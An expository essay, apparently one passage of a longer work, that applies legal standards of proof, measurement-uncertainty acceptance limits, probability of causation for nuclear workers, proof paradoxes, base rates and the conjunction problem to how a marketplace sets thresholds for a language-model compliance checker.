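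A factory in the guide makes resistors that must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500. About 90 in 100 are. The factory tests them with an ohmmeter whose standard uncertainty is 0.04 ohms and accepts readings within 0.18 ohms of the target. Out of 100 resistors, it accepts 83 good ones and one bad one, and rejects nine bad ones and seven good ones. (The guide calls accepting a bad item a "false positive", the opposite of the usual meaning in machine learning.)

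Only about 1% of the accepted resistors are out of tolerance, as the factory wanted. But the factory accepts a resistor that reads exactly 0.18 ohms above the target, even though it has about a 16% chance of being out of tolerance. It scraps one that reads slightly higher, even though that resistor is about 84% likely to be good. If a marketplace removed a listing at p = 0.16, the seller would complain, and an excellent average across all listings would be a poor answer.

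Even specialists can easily confuse the two kinds of risk. In another of the guide's examples, a manufacturer must keep the bad ball bearings it ships to at most 0.1% of production. The acceptance limit that achieves this gives a 7.5% global risk of rejecting good bearings. The guide explains this as meaning that 75 of every 1,000 bearings that fail inspection are good. Under its formula, however, 75 of every 1,000 bearings produced are good but rejected. About 116 of those 1,000 fail inspection, so roughly 65% of the rejected bearings are good, not 7.5%.

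The guide leaves the choice of acceptance limits to businesses and policymakers, because that choice depends on the consequences of mistakes. A regulator can use the guide to find which reading corresponds to 97.7%, but not to decide whether 97.7% is the right figure.

### Compensation for nuclear workers

A US law passed in 2000 gives the benefit of the doubt to nuclear weapons workers who develop cancer. A worker receives $150,000 and medical care if the cancer was "at least as likely as not" caused by radiation at work. The wording is close to the ordinary civil standard, except that the claimant wins a tie. The main difference is in how officials must calculate the probability.

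The Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidelines for Determining the Probability of Causation* (2002) give the formula:

probability of causation = radiation risk / (baseline risk + radiation risk).

If 100 workers out of 10,000 would have had a certain cancer anyway and radiation adds 25 cases, nobody can tell which 25 of the 125 cases radiation caused, so the probability of causation is 25/125, or 20%, for each worker with the cancer.

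Both risks are uncertain, and so is the dose. The current rule, in eCFR's *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (2002), lists several sources of uncertainty, including whether results from Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs apply to Americans. A computer program repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, which produces a range of probabilities. Officials take the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of the results fall below, and pay the claim if it is 50% or more. To refuse payment, the government must in effect be more than 99% confident that the probability of causation is below one half. Fredrick Vars's reading of the psychiatric commitment laws also required a level of confidence about a probability, but there the requirement protected the person the state wanted to confine.

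In *Implications of Claimant-Favorable Approaches Used in Dose and Probability of Causation Calculations*, Merwin, Stewart and colleagues (2008) calculated how this affects the standard for a worker born in 1936, exposed in the 1970s and diagnosed in 2000. They calculated the smallest dose that would qualify and the median probability of causation at that dose, both for a dose known exactly and for one known only to within roughly a factor of three. Doses are in rem, a unit of radiation exposure.

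| Cancer | Qualifying dose, known exactly | Median probability | Qualifying dose, uncertain | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia (most types) | 11.4 | 21.9% | 3.8 | 13.2% |
| Colon | 26.1 | 15.5% | 12.1 | 12.7% |
| Lung (never smoked) | 16.0 | 11.8% | 7.5 | 10.7% |
| Thyroid | 13.3 | 7.2% | 5.4 | 5.1% |

So the program pays for a thyroid cancer that, on the median estimate, has a 5% chance of having been caused by radiation. Treated as a threshold, 5.1% implies that wrongly refusing a sick worker is about 19 times as bad as wrongly paying one. The 21.9% for leukemia implies a ratio of less than 4. It is hard to think of a moral reason for that difference. It arises because scientists know more about radiation and leukemia than about radiation and the thyroid, so the gap between the median and the 99th percentile is smaller. (The mean of the range would be a better figure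 for p than the median, and probably somewhat higher, but Merwin and colleagues don't give it.)

Other rules favor the claimant too. If a cancer has spread and doctors can't find where it started, officials use whichever likely origin gives the highest probability that radiation caused it. If a worker has two separate cancers, with probabilities of 30% and 40%, officials calculate the chance that radiation caused at least one of them, which is 58%. Some claimants have had more than 100 skin cancers. Officials treat these as independent, so 100 of them at 1% each would give 63%. Because these rules are combined with the 99% limit, it is hard to say what standard of proof the program really applies.

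By September 2007, the program had paid about 32% of the decided claims. Merwin and colleagues compare this with a prediction that radiation caused at most one or two percent of the workers' cancers. If that prediction holds for the people who claimed, more than nine in ten payments went to people whose cancers had other causes. The prediction may be too low for claimants, since workers with high doses are more likely to claim. The share paid was still 26.5% in September 2023, according to *Calculating Probability of Causation (PC)* by NIOSH, the federal institute for occupational safety that runs the dose calculations.

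The 99% limit makes it very unlikely that a refused claim had a true probability of causation of 50% or more. But among 1,000 refused claims with a true probability of 5%, radiation would still have caused about 50 of the cancers. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee what Merwin and colleagues also write, that there is essentially no chance that a refused claim involves a cancer caused by radiation, though their statement is more plausible if the program overestimates most doses as heavily as they believe. The Department of Health and Human Services more carefully describes the limit as a way to avoid refusing workers whose cancers were *likely* to have come from radiation.

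NIOSH describes the 99% limit as giving each worker the benefit of the doubt, and there are good reasons to do so here. A mistaken payment costs taxpayers a fixed sum, while a mistaken refusal leaves a sick person without help from the government that exposed them. Congress also noted that the Department of Energy had a policy of fighting such claims in court, which discouraged workers from making them. Much of the uncertainty also exists because the workplaces did not monitor neutron radiation consistently in the 1940s and 1950s.

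The table shows that when the dose is poorly known, a colon cancer qualifies at less than half the dose otherwise required. Under the pesticide rule, a larger uncertainty helps the seller. In both schemes, weak evidence works against the government, which is usually best able to improve it. A marketplace could apply the same principle to its checker. If a guard band protects sellers, an unreliable checker lets more violations through, which gives the marketplace a reason to build a better one. If sellers must instead prove compliance, an unreliable checker removes more honest listings, and the sellers can do little about it.

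The 99th percentile comes from a random simulation, so running the program again can give a slightly different answer, which could change the outcome of a claim close to 50%. In August 2024, NIOSH's *Probability of Causation (PC) News & Updates* reported work on the precision of the figure. A language-model judge has the same problem if the threshold is 0.91 and it gives 0.90 on one run and 0.92 on the next.

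### Doping cases

Anti-doping law uses a verbal standard of proof alongside statistics. In New Zealand, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3* requires the Commission to prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of a hearing panel, "bearing in mind the seriousness of the allegation". This standard is higher than the balance of probability but lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so it is close to the American standard of clear and convincing evidence.

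A middle standard makes sense for these cases. A ban can end a career and ruin a reputation, which is worse than losing an ordinary civil suit but less severe than prison. A false pass also harms identifiable people, the competitors who finish behind someone who cheated. Because the standard refers to seriousness, it can rise with the seriousness of the charge. Lillquist would approve of that flexibility, although it makes the standard harder for an athlete to know in advance.

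The Athlete Biological Passport tracks markers in an athlete's blood and urine over time. A statistical model uses earlier samples to predict the range in which the athlete's next values should fall. If a value falls outside that range, experts examine the whole profile and consider explanations other than doping, such as illness or training at altitude.

Such a limit caps the rate of false flags, so the probability that a flagged athlete doped still depends on the base rate of doping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit flags one in 1,000 clean profiles and half of the profiles of athletes who dope. Among 10,000 clean athletes and 100 who dope, it flags 10 clean profiles and 50 doped ones, so 83% of the flagged profiles are real cases. If only 10 athletes dope and the number of clean athletes stays the same, it flags 10 clean profiles and five doped ones, and the share falls to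 a third. A panel could reasonably be comfortable with the first figure but not the second, even though the limit is the same. This is why the experts' review matters, and why an anti-doping body would be wrong to describe a "99.9% limit" as 99.9% proof.

### Rules without a measuring instrument

The pesticide rule can put a number on reasonable doubt because legislators have already decided how much residue food may contain, which is a hard question about safety and farming. The laboratory only has to determine whether the residue exceeds that limit. OIML limits its guide to this situation, in which an item has a single measurable property with essentially one true value, and assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for known systematic errors. The radiation program cannot measure causation directly, but it has doses, as well as risk models built from studies of exposed people.

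A checker that applies the rule "no listing may mislead" has nothing comparable. Its score of 0.8 for the herbal tea does not measure how misleading the listing is, and its error has no unit. Running the judge 20 times and using the spread of the scores as u would measure only how consistent the judge is. If it misreads a regional expression the same way every time, the spread will be close to zero even though all 20 scores are wrong. European regulators avoided this mistake by basing their 50% on comparisons between laboratories, not on one laboratory's repeat measurements. A marketplace could compare several models and human reviewers on the same listings, but with a rule this vague, some of the disagreement would be about what the rule means.

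UKAS has a partial solution for tests that depend on judgment. In one of its examples, an inspector classifies the fading of an artificially aged textile by eye as none, mild, moderate, strong or total. UKAS considers it meaningless to calculate a measurement uncertainty for "moderate". Instead, the laboratory tests the inspector on reference samples and reports the verdict with the inspector's error rate, which is below 0.5% in this example.

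A marketplace could do this with a language-model judge, though it would take more work than the example suggests. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.5%, the judge would have to classify about 600 reference listings in a row without a mistake. Each listing needs an answer that competent people accept, which tends to exclude borderline cases. A judge could therefore pass the test with an error rate of 0.4% and still be wrong about a third of the listings that sellers dispute.

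## Whether a high probability is enough for a finding of violation

So far, the checker has flagged every item whose probability of violation reaches the threshold. Many lawyers and philosophers think courts need more than a high probability, because in some cases a verdict against the defendant seems wrong even with one. These cases, known as the proof paradox, challenge legal probabilism, the view that a standard of proof is simply a probability threshold.

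### The standard cases

In February 1941, Betty Smith was driving through Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her to swerve into a parked car. She did not get a clear look at the bus, and there were no other witnesses. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus line on that street, because the bus was more likely to be theirs than a private or chartered one. She lost, and the state's highest court upheld the decision. Justice Spalding wrote that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favored her somewhat, but this was not enough. Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, finds the result remarkable because she should have won by the textbook civil standard.

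The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three invented cases that isolate the problem.

| Case | What the court knows | Probability | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue bus (Laurence Tribe, 1971) | A bus ran down a color-blind woman. One company owns 80% of the town's buses and a rival owns the rest. | 80% | More likely than not |
| Gatecrashers (L. Jonathan Cohen, 1977) | Of 1,000 spectators at a rodeo, 499 paid. There were no paper tickets, and nobody can identify who paid. | 50.1% | More likely than not |
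| Prison yard (Charles Nesson, 1979) | Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 killed a guard. Nobody can tell which one took no part. | 99% | Beyond a reasonable doubt |

In each case the probability passes the usual threshold, yet most people who consider these cases would not hold the bus company, a randomly chosen spectator or a randomly chosen prisoner liable.

In *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, Steele and Colyvan (2023) compare two versions of the bus case. In one, 60% of the buses on the street are blue. In the other, half are blue, and the victim, who identifies bus colors correctly 60% of the time, testifies that a blue bus hit her. The probability that a blue bus hit her is 0.6 in both, but many people are more comfortable awarding damages on the testimony than on the proportion of blue buses. Psychologists call this the Wells effect, after Gary Wells, who studied it in 1992.

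### The compliance version

Pawitan (2022), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, imagines a place where 60% of self-employed businessmen cheat on their taxes. No judge there would convict a self-employed businessman on that figure alone, because the same figure would justify convicting all the others.

Suppose the marketplace forbids sellers to pay for reviews. Investigators examine 200 accounts created by a bulk sign-up service and find that 190 of them bought reviews. The checker then assesses another account from the same service. It has access only to the public page, where paid and honest reviews look alike, so nothing specific to this account points to a violation. The checker reports a 0.95 probability of violation, which is above the 0.91 threshold for closing an account.

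Under the cost formula, the marketplace should close the account. If it closes 1,000 such accounts, about 50 honest sellers lose their businesses, at 10 units of harm each, for a total of 500. If it leaves them all open, about 950 violations continue, at 1 unit each. Refusing to act on the group figure therefore causes 450 more units of harm, and anyone who wants the marketplace to refuse should be able to explain what it gains by doing so.

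This problem can't arise in its pure form under the rule against cure claims, because a listing can break that rule only through its own words. A listing that makes no such claim complies, however many similar sellers break the rule. But group information can still raise the score of an ambiguous listing. The tea listing may have scored 0.8 because of the line about arthritis, or partly because many herbal tea listings on the site break the rule, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

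### Accepting the verdict

Hedden and Colyvan (2019), in *Legal Probabilism*, defend the threshold view on grounds of accuracy. If probabilities are calibrated and courts convict only at 95% or higher, at least 95% of convicted people are guilty, whatever kind of evidence produced the probabilities. Courts already convict on eyewitness identifications that may be less reliable than the 99% probability in the prison yard case. Hedden and Colyvan call the reluctance to convict on statistics an "intuition" and suggest there may be no objection in principle to such convictions. The law review article *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues more narrowly that even if there are reasons unrelated to accuracy for not believing something on statistics alone, it doesn't neatly follow that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility.

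Defenders of this view still have to explain why the intuition is so common. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, suggests that the risk of error is explicit in a statistic but harder to calculate and easier to overlook in eyewitness testimony. He doubts that this difference can justify a strong moral distinction. Steele and Colyvan think readers may be objecting to features of the hypothetical cases. A bus timetable could show whether blue buses run on that street at that hour, and it is strange to decide the case without checking one. Convicting one prisoner when 99 others are equally suspect is also unfair for reasons unrelated to the quality of the evidence. Steele and Colyvan report no strong intuition against convicting all 100.

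Smith argues in *Against Legal Probabilism* that even a 99% probability of guilt is not enough to convict. In his example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that one of them paid. The police arrest Joe, and the court convicts him because he is 99% likely to be a thief. Security footage then identifies the other 99. The evidence against each of them is the same as the evidence against Joe, so the court must convict them too. It would then have convicted all 100, knowing that one was innocent. No court may do that, so Smith concludes that it should not have convicted Joe. Thomas Starkie made a similar argument in an 1824 treatise on evidence.

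A probabilist can reply that every legal system convicts some innocent people. Smith answers that tolerating a risk of mistakes is different from deliberately convicting someone innocent. He accepts that the argument doesn't cover all statistical evidence, because it applies only to a group that certainly contains an innocent member.

Smith's distinction is harder to maintain for a checker. Closing 1,000 accounts from the sign-up service would close about 50 honest ones, and so would closing 1,000 accounts that each scored 0.95 on separate evidence. A designer with calibrated scores can predict both results equally well. The cases do differ for the honest seller, who can explain a suspicious payment but has no particular allegation to answer if the account was closed because of the sign-up service.

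### Evidence that would have been different

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) begins with an example about lottery tickets. Before seeing the result, someone with a one-in-a-million ticket doesn't know that it has lost. Someone whose ticket had better odds does know after reading the winning numbers in a newspaper, even if a possible misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million probability that the ticket won. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the lottery odds would have been the same.

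A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. A verdict against a bus company based on its market share fails this test. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the first company would still own most of the buses, and the court would still have ruled against it. A reliable witness would probably have given different testimony in that case.

Enoch and colleagues then raise a problem for their own account. They imagine a parent choosing between two criminal justice systems for her children. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other is less strict about evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism, because accuracy matters more than whether a verdict counts as knowledge. So they defend the distinction by its effect on incentives instead. If a stadium can win a lawsuit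 just by showing how many spectators sneaked in, a spectator will lose whether or not he paid, so the threat of a lawsuit gives him no reason to pay.

The seller from the sign-up service likewise loses the account whether or not they buy reviews. Closing such accounts does discourage people from using the service, which may be worthwhile if the service exists mainly to help cheats. Closing the accounts of sellers from a particular region would have no such effect, because they can't easily leave the region.

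Smith objects that whether evidence is sensitive depends on facts the court doesn't have. Suppose a witness truthfully reports a blue bus but hates the company and would have blamed it anyway. Her testimony is insensitive, yet a court that doesn't know about the grudge may rely on it. Or suppose Joe stole his television on impulse and would otherwise have gone home with nothing. The evidence that he carried one out of the shop is sensitive, but most people would still refuse to convict him on it. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) maintain that their account can handle the counterexamples.

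The objection is weaker for a checker that reads text, because its builder can change the evidence and run the checker again. If replacing the arthritis line with "a pleasant drink after dinner" lowers the tea's score from 0.8 to 0.05, the score depended on that line. If the score drops only to 0.7, most of it came from something else. The test is less useful for paid reviews, since nobody can produce the page as it would have looked if the seller hadn't paid.

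Some writers deny that individual evidence differs in kind from statistics, because a witness's testimony also places the defendant in a class, that of people identified by similar witnesses. This is even clearer for a language model's verdict, since the model learned from other texts what a health claim looks like. *Just probabilities* (Lee-Stronach, 2023) offers a way to treat standards of proof as probability thresholds and still distinguish individual evidence from statistics, by requiring that the probabilities come from causal inference as well as statistics. A payment to a review broker is part of the violation or an effect of it, whereas using a certain sign-up service may only be correlated with it.

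### Errors that need an explanation

Smith's own proposal is that every finding of guilt or liability needs normic support, in addition to any probability threshold the law imposes. He says that evidence gives a claim normic support when, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If a witness testifies that the bus was blue and it was red, there must be some explanation for the error. Perhaps she was lying or hallucinating, or another company's bus had a blue logo. But if 90% of the buses are blue and this one was red, no explanation is needed.

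Smith's test doesn't exclude statistical evidence. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), a Michigan court held Hertz responsible for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, after hearing that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Writers often cite this as a verdict based on statistics alone. Smith disagrees, because a Hertz logo on a truck Hertz didn't own would call for an explanation.

DNA evidence is a harder case for Smith. Police sometimes find a suspect only by searching a database for a profile that matches a sample from the crime scene. An innocent person can match by chance, without any error or tampering that would need explaining, so a conviction on the match alone fails Smith's test. Some American courts have allowed such convictions. A Missouri court wrote in 2008 that a match was sufficient where the chance of another source was one in a quintillion and casual contact could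 not explain the sample. Smith leaves open whether to reject the convictions or his own standard. He also acknowledges that he hasn't explained why normic support should matter in law, so the charge of fetishism applies to him too.

This matters in practice because when a mistaken verdict has an explanation, a reviewer can look for it on appeal. A marketplace could require its language-model judge to quote the words that break the rule. If the judge quotes "cures arthritis" from a listing that actually complied, a reviewer may discover that the full sentence read "no tea cures arthritis". However, a model can quote a passage that had little influence on its score, so the builder should also remove the passage and check that the score falls.

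### Knowledge and the remaining alternatives

Sarah Moss proposed in 2018 that the standards of proof require knowledge, including knowledge of probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her account, the civil standard requires at least 50% confidence that the defendant is liable, and that confidence must amount to knowledge. The criminal standard requires knowledge that the defendant is guilty, or at least that guilt is extremely likely.

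Her proposal fits a common theory of knowledge, that a person knows something only if the evidence rules out the relevant alternatives. In the prison yard, one alternative is that the defendant is the prisoner who took no part, and the 99% figure does not rule that out. Ross describes Georgi Gardiner's similar view that statistics fail to eliminate the salient possibilities of error.

*Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper by Enoch and others, discusses the objection under the name "knowledge-fetishism". Like the sensitivity requirement, a knowledge requirement may lead a court to reject evidence that would have reduced its mistakes. Ross thinks the opposition to statistics has gone too far in civil law. He argues that justice sometimes requires a court to impose liability based on bare statistics, a position he calls heretical among recent philosophers. The California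 Supreme Court did something close to this in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Several companies had sold the same harmful drug, nobody could tell whose product had injured the plaintiff, and the court used market shares to assign liability.

A designer can list the alternatives a checker must rule out, even though nobody can program it to have knowledge in Moss's sense. For a cure claim, these might be that the seller is quoting someone to disagree with them, that the sentence is about a different product, and that "cure" refers to curing meat. The designer has to decide which alternatives are relevant, and the list will miss some. Still, a reviewer can see whether the checker considered each one, which isn't possible with only a score of 0.95.

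### Comparing explanations

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo reject probability thresholds in their theory of relative plausibility. *Decision Theory, Relative Plausibility and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, by Biedermann, Caruso and Kotsoglou, explains that under this theory, a civil court asks which side's account better explains the evidence. If one man says he lent another $500 and the other says he never received it, the court compares the two stories and doesn't need to estimate a probability. A criminal court convicts only if the prosecution has a plausible explanation and there is no plausible explanation consistent with innocence. The accused is therefore acquitted if the innocent explanation is plausible, even when the prosecution's is better.

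This is a good description of how lawyers argue, and Allen and Pardo count the absence of numbers as an advantage. Dale Nance objects that requiring the innocent explanation to be "plausible" does little to settle the difficult question of how strong a doubt must be before it is reasonable. Biedermann and colleagues try to supply a criterion by treating the judgment of plausibility as a decision with two possible errors, which leads back to Kaplan's comparison of expected costs.

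Lazic (2026) argues in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* that the two theories answer different questions. The argument uses David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves and how it solves it. A program that turns 5, 6, 1, 8, 3 into 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 is sorting numbers, and many different procedures could do that. Allen and Pardo's theory of relative plausibility describes a court's task, which is to compare explanations. Probability theory provides a method for doing so consistently. Evidence that jurors don't calculate therefore doesn't support relative plausibility over probabilism.

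Lazic also uses a theorem by Richard Cox, which shows that any numerical scale of plausibility satisfying some basic consistency conditions follows the laws of probability. For such a scale,

relative plausibility = P(prosecution's explanation | evidence) / P(defense's explanation | evidence).

The equation is sound, but it doesn't make the two theories equivalent because, as Lazic himself notes, the two explanations need not cover every possibility. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that the seller paid for reviews, a 0.2 probability that the seller's innocent explanation is true, and a 0.4 probability that some other innocent explanation is true. The marketplace wins a direct comparison because its explanation is twice as probable as the seller's. But it loses under a threshold of one half because the probability of a violation is only 0.4. Here the two theories would agree on who should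 win only if the comparison counted every way the seller might have complied in the seller's favor.

The equation also does not resolve the proof paradox. In Tribe's case, a probability of 80% and a relative plausibility of 4 both mean that the blue company is four times as likely as its rival to have owned the bus.

Before a language-model judge decides, a designer can ask it for the best reading of a listing as a violation and the best reading of it as compliant. That gives the seller something to dispute. But language models can usually produce some innocent reading. If any plausible one were enough to prevent a flag, as in a criminal trial, the marketplace would still need to say how plausible a reading has to be.

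### The weight of the evidence

John Maynard Keynes pointed out in 1921 that a probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability of a claim, but it always adds to what he called the weight of the evidence. (Statisticians also use this phrase for a different quantity, the logarithm of the odds or of a likelihood ratio.) Cohen and Nance brought a similar concern into law. Nance would not impose liability when evidence reasonably expected at trial is missing.

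Suppose two accounts each have a 0.9 probability of having bought reviews. For one account, investigators have read the payment records, questioned the seller and contacted the reviewers, and some doubt remains. For the other, the checker has seen only the public page but could easily open the payment records, which would almost settle the matter. Closing either account now has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10, or 1 unit, and leaving it open has an expected loss of 0.9, so the marketplace should leave both open. But reading the second account's records would remove nearly all of the 0.9, so the marketplace should read them if the burden of doing so is smaller than the loss it removes.

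Decision theory can therefore explain part of the importance of weight, because when a record is thin, an easy check is often available. This explains the blue bus case well, since the plaintiff could have looked for a timetable. It doesn't explain the gatecrasher or prisoner cases, where we are told to assume that there is nothing more to find. Whether a record is thin is a separate question from what a checker should do about it, including when to pass it to a person.

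Steele and Colyvan offer a different probabilist explanation. A case that rests on one statistical model is open to challenge because the model may be wrong. They call this uncertainty about the model "meta-uncertainty" and regard it as a matter of degree, with "naked" statistics at one extreme. In the sign-up example, if investigators chose the 200 accounts at random, finding 190 violations suggests a true share between about 91% and 97%. If they chose accounts that customers had complained about, the share among the other accounts could be far lower, and examining more complaints would not correct the error.

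The probability also depends on which group the seller is compared with. The same seller may belong to another group, such as accounts that have gone three years without a complaint, of which perhaps 3% bought reviews. Ideally the marketplace would use the share among accounts that fit both descriptions, but there might be only six, too few for a reliable estimate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a group the reference class problem. It also affects individual evidence, because a court can judge the same witness by the record of nervous witnesses or by the record of witnesses who give detailed descriptions.

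Completeness is probably the easiest demand in this debate for a checker to meet. For each rule, a designer can list the records that must be present before the checker may find a violation, such as the full text, the photographs and the seller's reply. The designer can also test how easily one more document would overturn the score. If an ordinary invoice from the seller would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.2, the score is a poor basis for a finding until somebody has asked for the invoice.

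### Where base rates belong

The probability of violation, p, should take into account the share of all items that break the rule. Suppose a listing's wording is four times as likely to appear in violating listings as in compliant ones. The listing then has a 0.8 probability of violation if half of all listings break the rule, but only about 0.04 if 1% do. A checker that ignored base rates would report 0.8 in both cases. Where only 1% of listings break the rule, about 96 of every 100 listings it removed at that score would have complied. Banning the use of base rates would therefore hurt honest sellers wherever violations are rare.

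If p already includes the base rate, the base rate should not also affect the threshold p*, which depends on the harms of the two errors. A designer who lowers p* for a rule because many people break it counts the base rate twice. If the checker reports only a likelihood ratio, the designer has to include the base rate in the threshold instead, which gives the same verdicts. Of the cases discussed so far, only Kaplow's rule for deterring violations does not use the base rate in either place.

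The rate in a seller's own group raises a harder question. The table shows three accounts. Its figures, 95% for the sign-up service and 1% for the whole site, are invented.

| Account | Likelihood ratio of its own evidence | p, using the group rate | p, using the site-wide rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the service, with nothing suspicious | 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| From the service, with a burst of praise in one night | 5 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
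| Not from the service, with a payment to a review broker | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

With a threshold of 0.91, a marketplace that uses the group rate closes all three accounts. A marketplace that ignores the group rate closes only the third, although the second is 99% likely to have bought reviews. As a compromise, the marketplace could use the group rate when calculating p but also require a minimum likelihood ratio, say 3, from the account's own evidence. It would then close the second and third accounts and leave the first open.

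This gives critics of probabilism much of what they want. The marketplace can show every seller who loses an account something they did, or something on their record, and the seller can respond to it. Honest sellers can also do more to stay out of trouble. In exchange, the marketplace accepts the 450 units of harm for every 1,000 accounts like the first. The minimum of 3 doesn't come from any of the theories, so the marketplace would have to choose it by deciding how much that protection is worth.

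Using group rates is easier to justify when choosing which accounts to investigate, or when taking precautions that don't blame anyone. Enoch and colleagues note that a deli's bad record is a good reason to avoid its sandwiches. But investigators who look only at accounts from the sign-up service will find violations only there, which can make the service look like the source of nearly all of them. The marketplace should also investigate a random sample of its other accounts so that it can reliably estimate how common violations are across the whole site.

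## Rules with several elements

Many rules have several parts, which lawyers call elements, and whoever alleges a violation must prove all of them. Suppose the marketplace forbids unlicensed sellers to list medicines. The checker reports a 0.7 probability that the herbal tea counts as a medicine and a 0.7 probability that its seller has no license. Each element is more likely than not. But if the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so the listing is slightly more likely to comply than to break the rule.

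L. Jonathan Cohen raised the conjunction problem in 1977 against the view that a standard of proof is a probability threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common-law courts arguably assume that a party who proves two facts to the required standard has also proved them together, but probabilities do not combine that way. If three independent elements each have a probability of 0.6, the whole claim has a probability of only 0.216. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) points out that, on the threshold view, disputing a second element also raises the standard for the first. A plaintiff must prove a single disputed element to just over 0.5, but if the defendant also disputes a second, independent element, the plaintiff needs about 0.71 on both.

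### What judges tell juries

The conjunction problem produces contradictory verdicts only if a plaintiff wins by proving each element separately and must also prove the claim as a whole. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, read the model jury instructions of American states and federal circuits and counted 11 of 47 civil sets and 15 of 45 criminal sets that create the problem. In the District of Columbia, for example, the judge lists the elements of negligence and tells jurors that if the plaintiff proves each one, "your verdict must be for [Plaintiff]".

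Most of the other sets require proof of each element without saying that this is enough, so jurors may still reject a claim that is improbable as a whole. Checking the elements is then a quick test, which Schwartz and Sober call an entailment check. A claim can't be more probable than its least probable element, so if one element falls below the standard, the claim fails. If every element passes, the jury still has to consider the whole claim.

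The count depends on how one reads some ambiguous words. Schwartz and Sober took "each" and "every" to refer to the elements one at a time, and "all" to refer to them together. Some courts also give jurors a form with a separate question for each element, and a juror who answers yes to every question has no straightforward way to find for the defendant.

The wording of the instructions may make little difference, because few people multiply the probabilities of the elements. Irvine (2024), in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, asked 766 people to decide a dispute over a house whose seller had described faulty plumbing as excellent. Some had to decide two elements and others four. The average probability they gave for the buyer's whole case was 66% with two elements and 68% with four, although stronger evidence raised it from 53% to 82%. For 41 participants, the probabilities they gave for each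 element were all above the standard, but the product was below it. Of these, 33 found for the buyer. A second experiment found no difference between instructions that contained the conjunction problem and instructions that did not.

Across four studies, Irvine found that most people averaged the probabilities of the elements and fewer than 10% multiplied them. Multiplying is correct only if the elements are independent, but averaging is wrong whenever their probabilities differ. If one element has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the average is 0.7, but the probability that both are true can't exceed 0.5. A marketplace that asks reviewers for an overall impression of a rule with several elements may therefore get figures that are too high.

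### How the elements are related

The general formula for two elements, A and B, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. In the medicine example, learning that the tea is a medicine tells us little about the seller's license, so P(B | A) stays at 0.7. Other elements support each other. Suppose a rule forbids health claims that the seller knows to be false. Nobody can know that a claim is false unless it is false, so if the seller's knowledge has a probability of 0.7, the whole violation does too.

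Schwartz and Sober think most elements of legal claims are related in this way, though less completely. In their example, the defendant is 95% likely to have been at fault if he caused the injury, so causation needs a probability of only 52.63% for the whole claim to reach 50%. Scholars who multiply the separate probabilities therefore exaggerate how many claims fail. Dependence reduces the gap between the probability of each element and that of the whole claim, but does not always close it. Two elements that each have a probability of 0.7 can have a joint probability anywhere from 0.4, if one tends to be true when the other is false, to 0.7, if they are always true together.

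Courts have convicted people on calculations that ignored this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Collins robbery trial in Los Angeles, where a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard (1 in 10) and a mustache (1 in 4) to show that only one couple in 12 million would fit the description. Men with beards often have mustaches, so multiplying made the combination look rarer than it was. In the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a pediatrician squared a 1 in 8,543 chance of sudden infant death to get 1 in 73 million, although the brothers may have shared a genetic or environmental risk. Higher courts reversed both convictions.

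### Which probability must meet the standard

The simplest solution is to apply the standard to the whole claim, which follows from the threshold formula because p is the probability that the defendant is liable. If a court grants 1,000 claims that each have a probability of 0.216, it makes about 784 mistakes, compared with about 216 if it refuses them all, so refusing them does less harm if both kinds of error are equally harmful. The result doesn't depend on how many elements the drafters divided the claim into.

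Plaintiffs with several disputed elements need strong proof of each. Schwartz and Sober regard the sense that this is unfair as a mathematical mistake, since a claim with more uncertain parts is less likely to be true. But they hesitate to recommend changing jury instructions before anyone has shown that juries reach wrong results.

Alternatively, a legal system can apply the standard to each element as a matter of policy. Lazic argues that we can use probability theory to work out the consequences of such a rule but not to decide whether to adopt it, just as we can use it to calculate the chances of a blackjack hand but not to explain why 21 matters. That is true, but the consequences still need defending. In one defense, summarized by Schwartz and Sober, the legal scholar Saul Levmore argued that a low requirement for the whole claim compensates plaintiffs for having to persuade several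 jurors to agree. This defense doesn't apply to a marketplace with a single checker, where no such agreement is needed.

Lazic also argues that the problem disappears when we compare odds. Two elements at 0.7 give (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3), or about 5.4 in the plaintiff's favor. But this is the ratio of the 0.49 probability that both elements are true to the 0.09 probability that both are false. It leaves out the 0.42 probability that exactly one is true, in which case the plaintiff should also lose.

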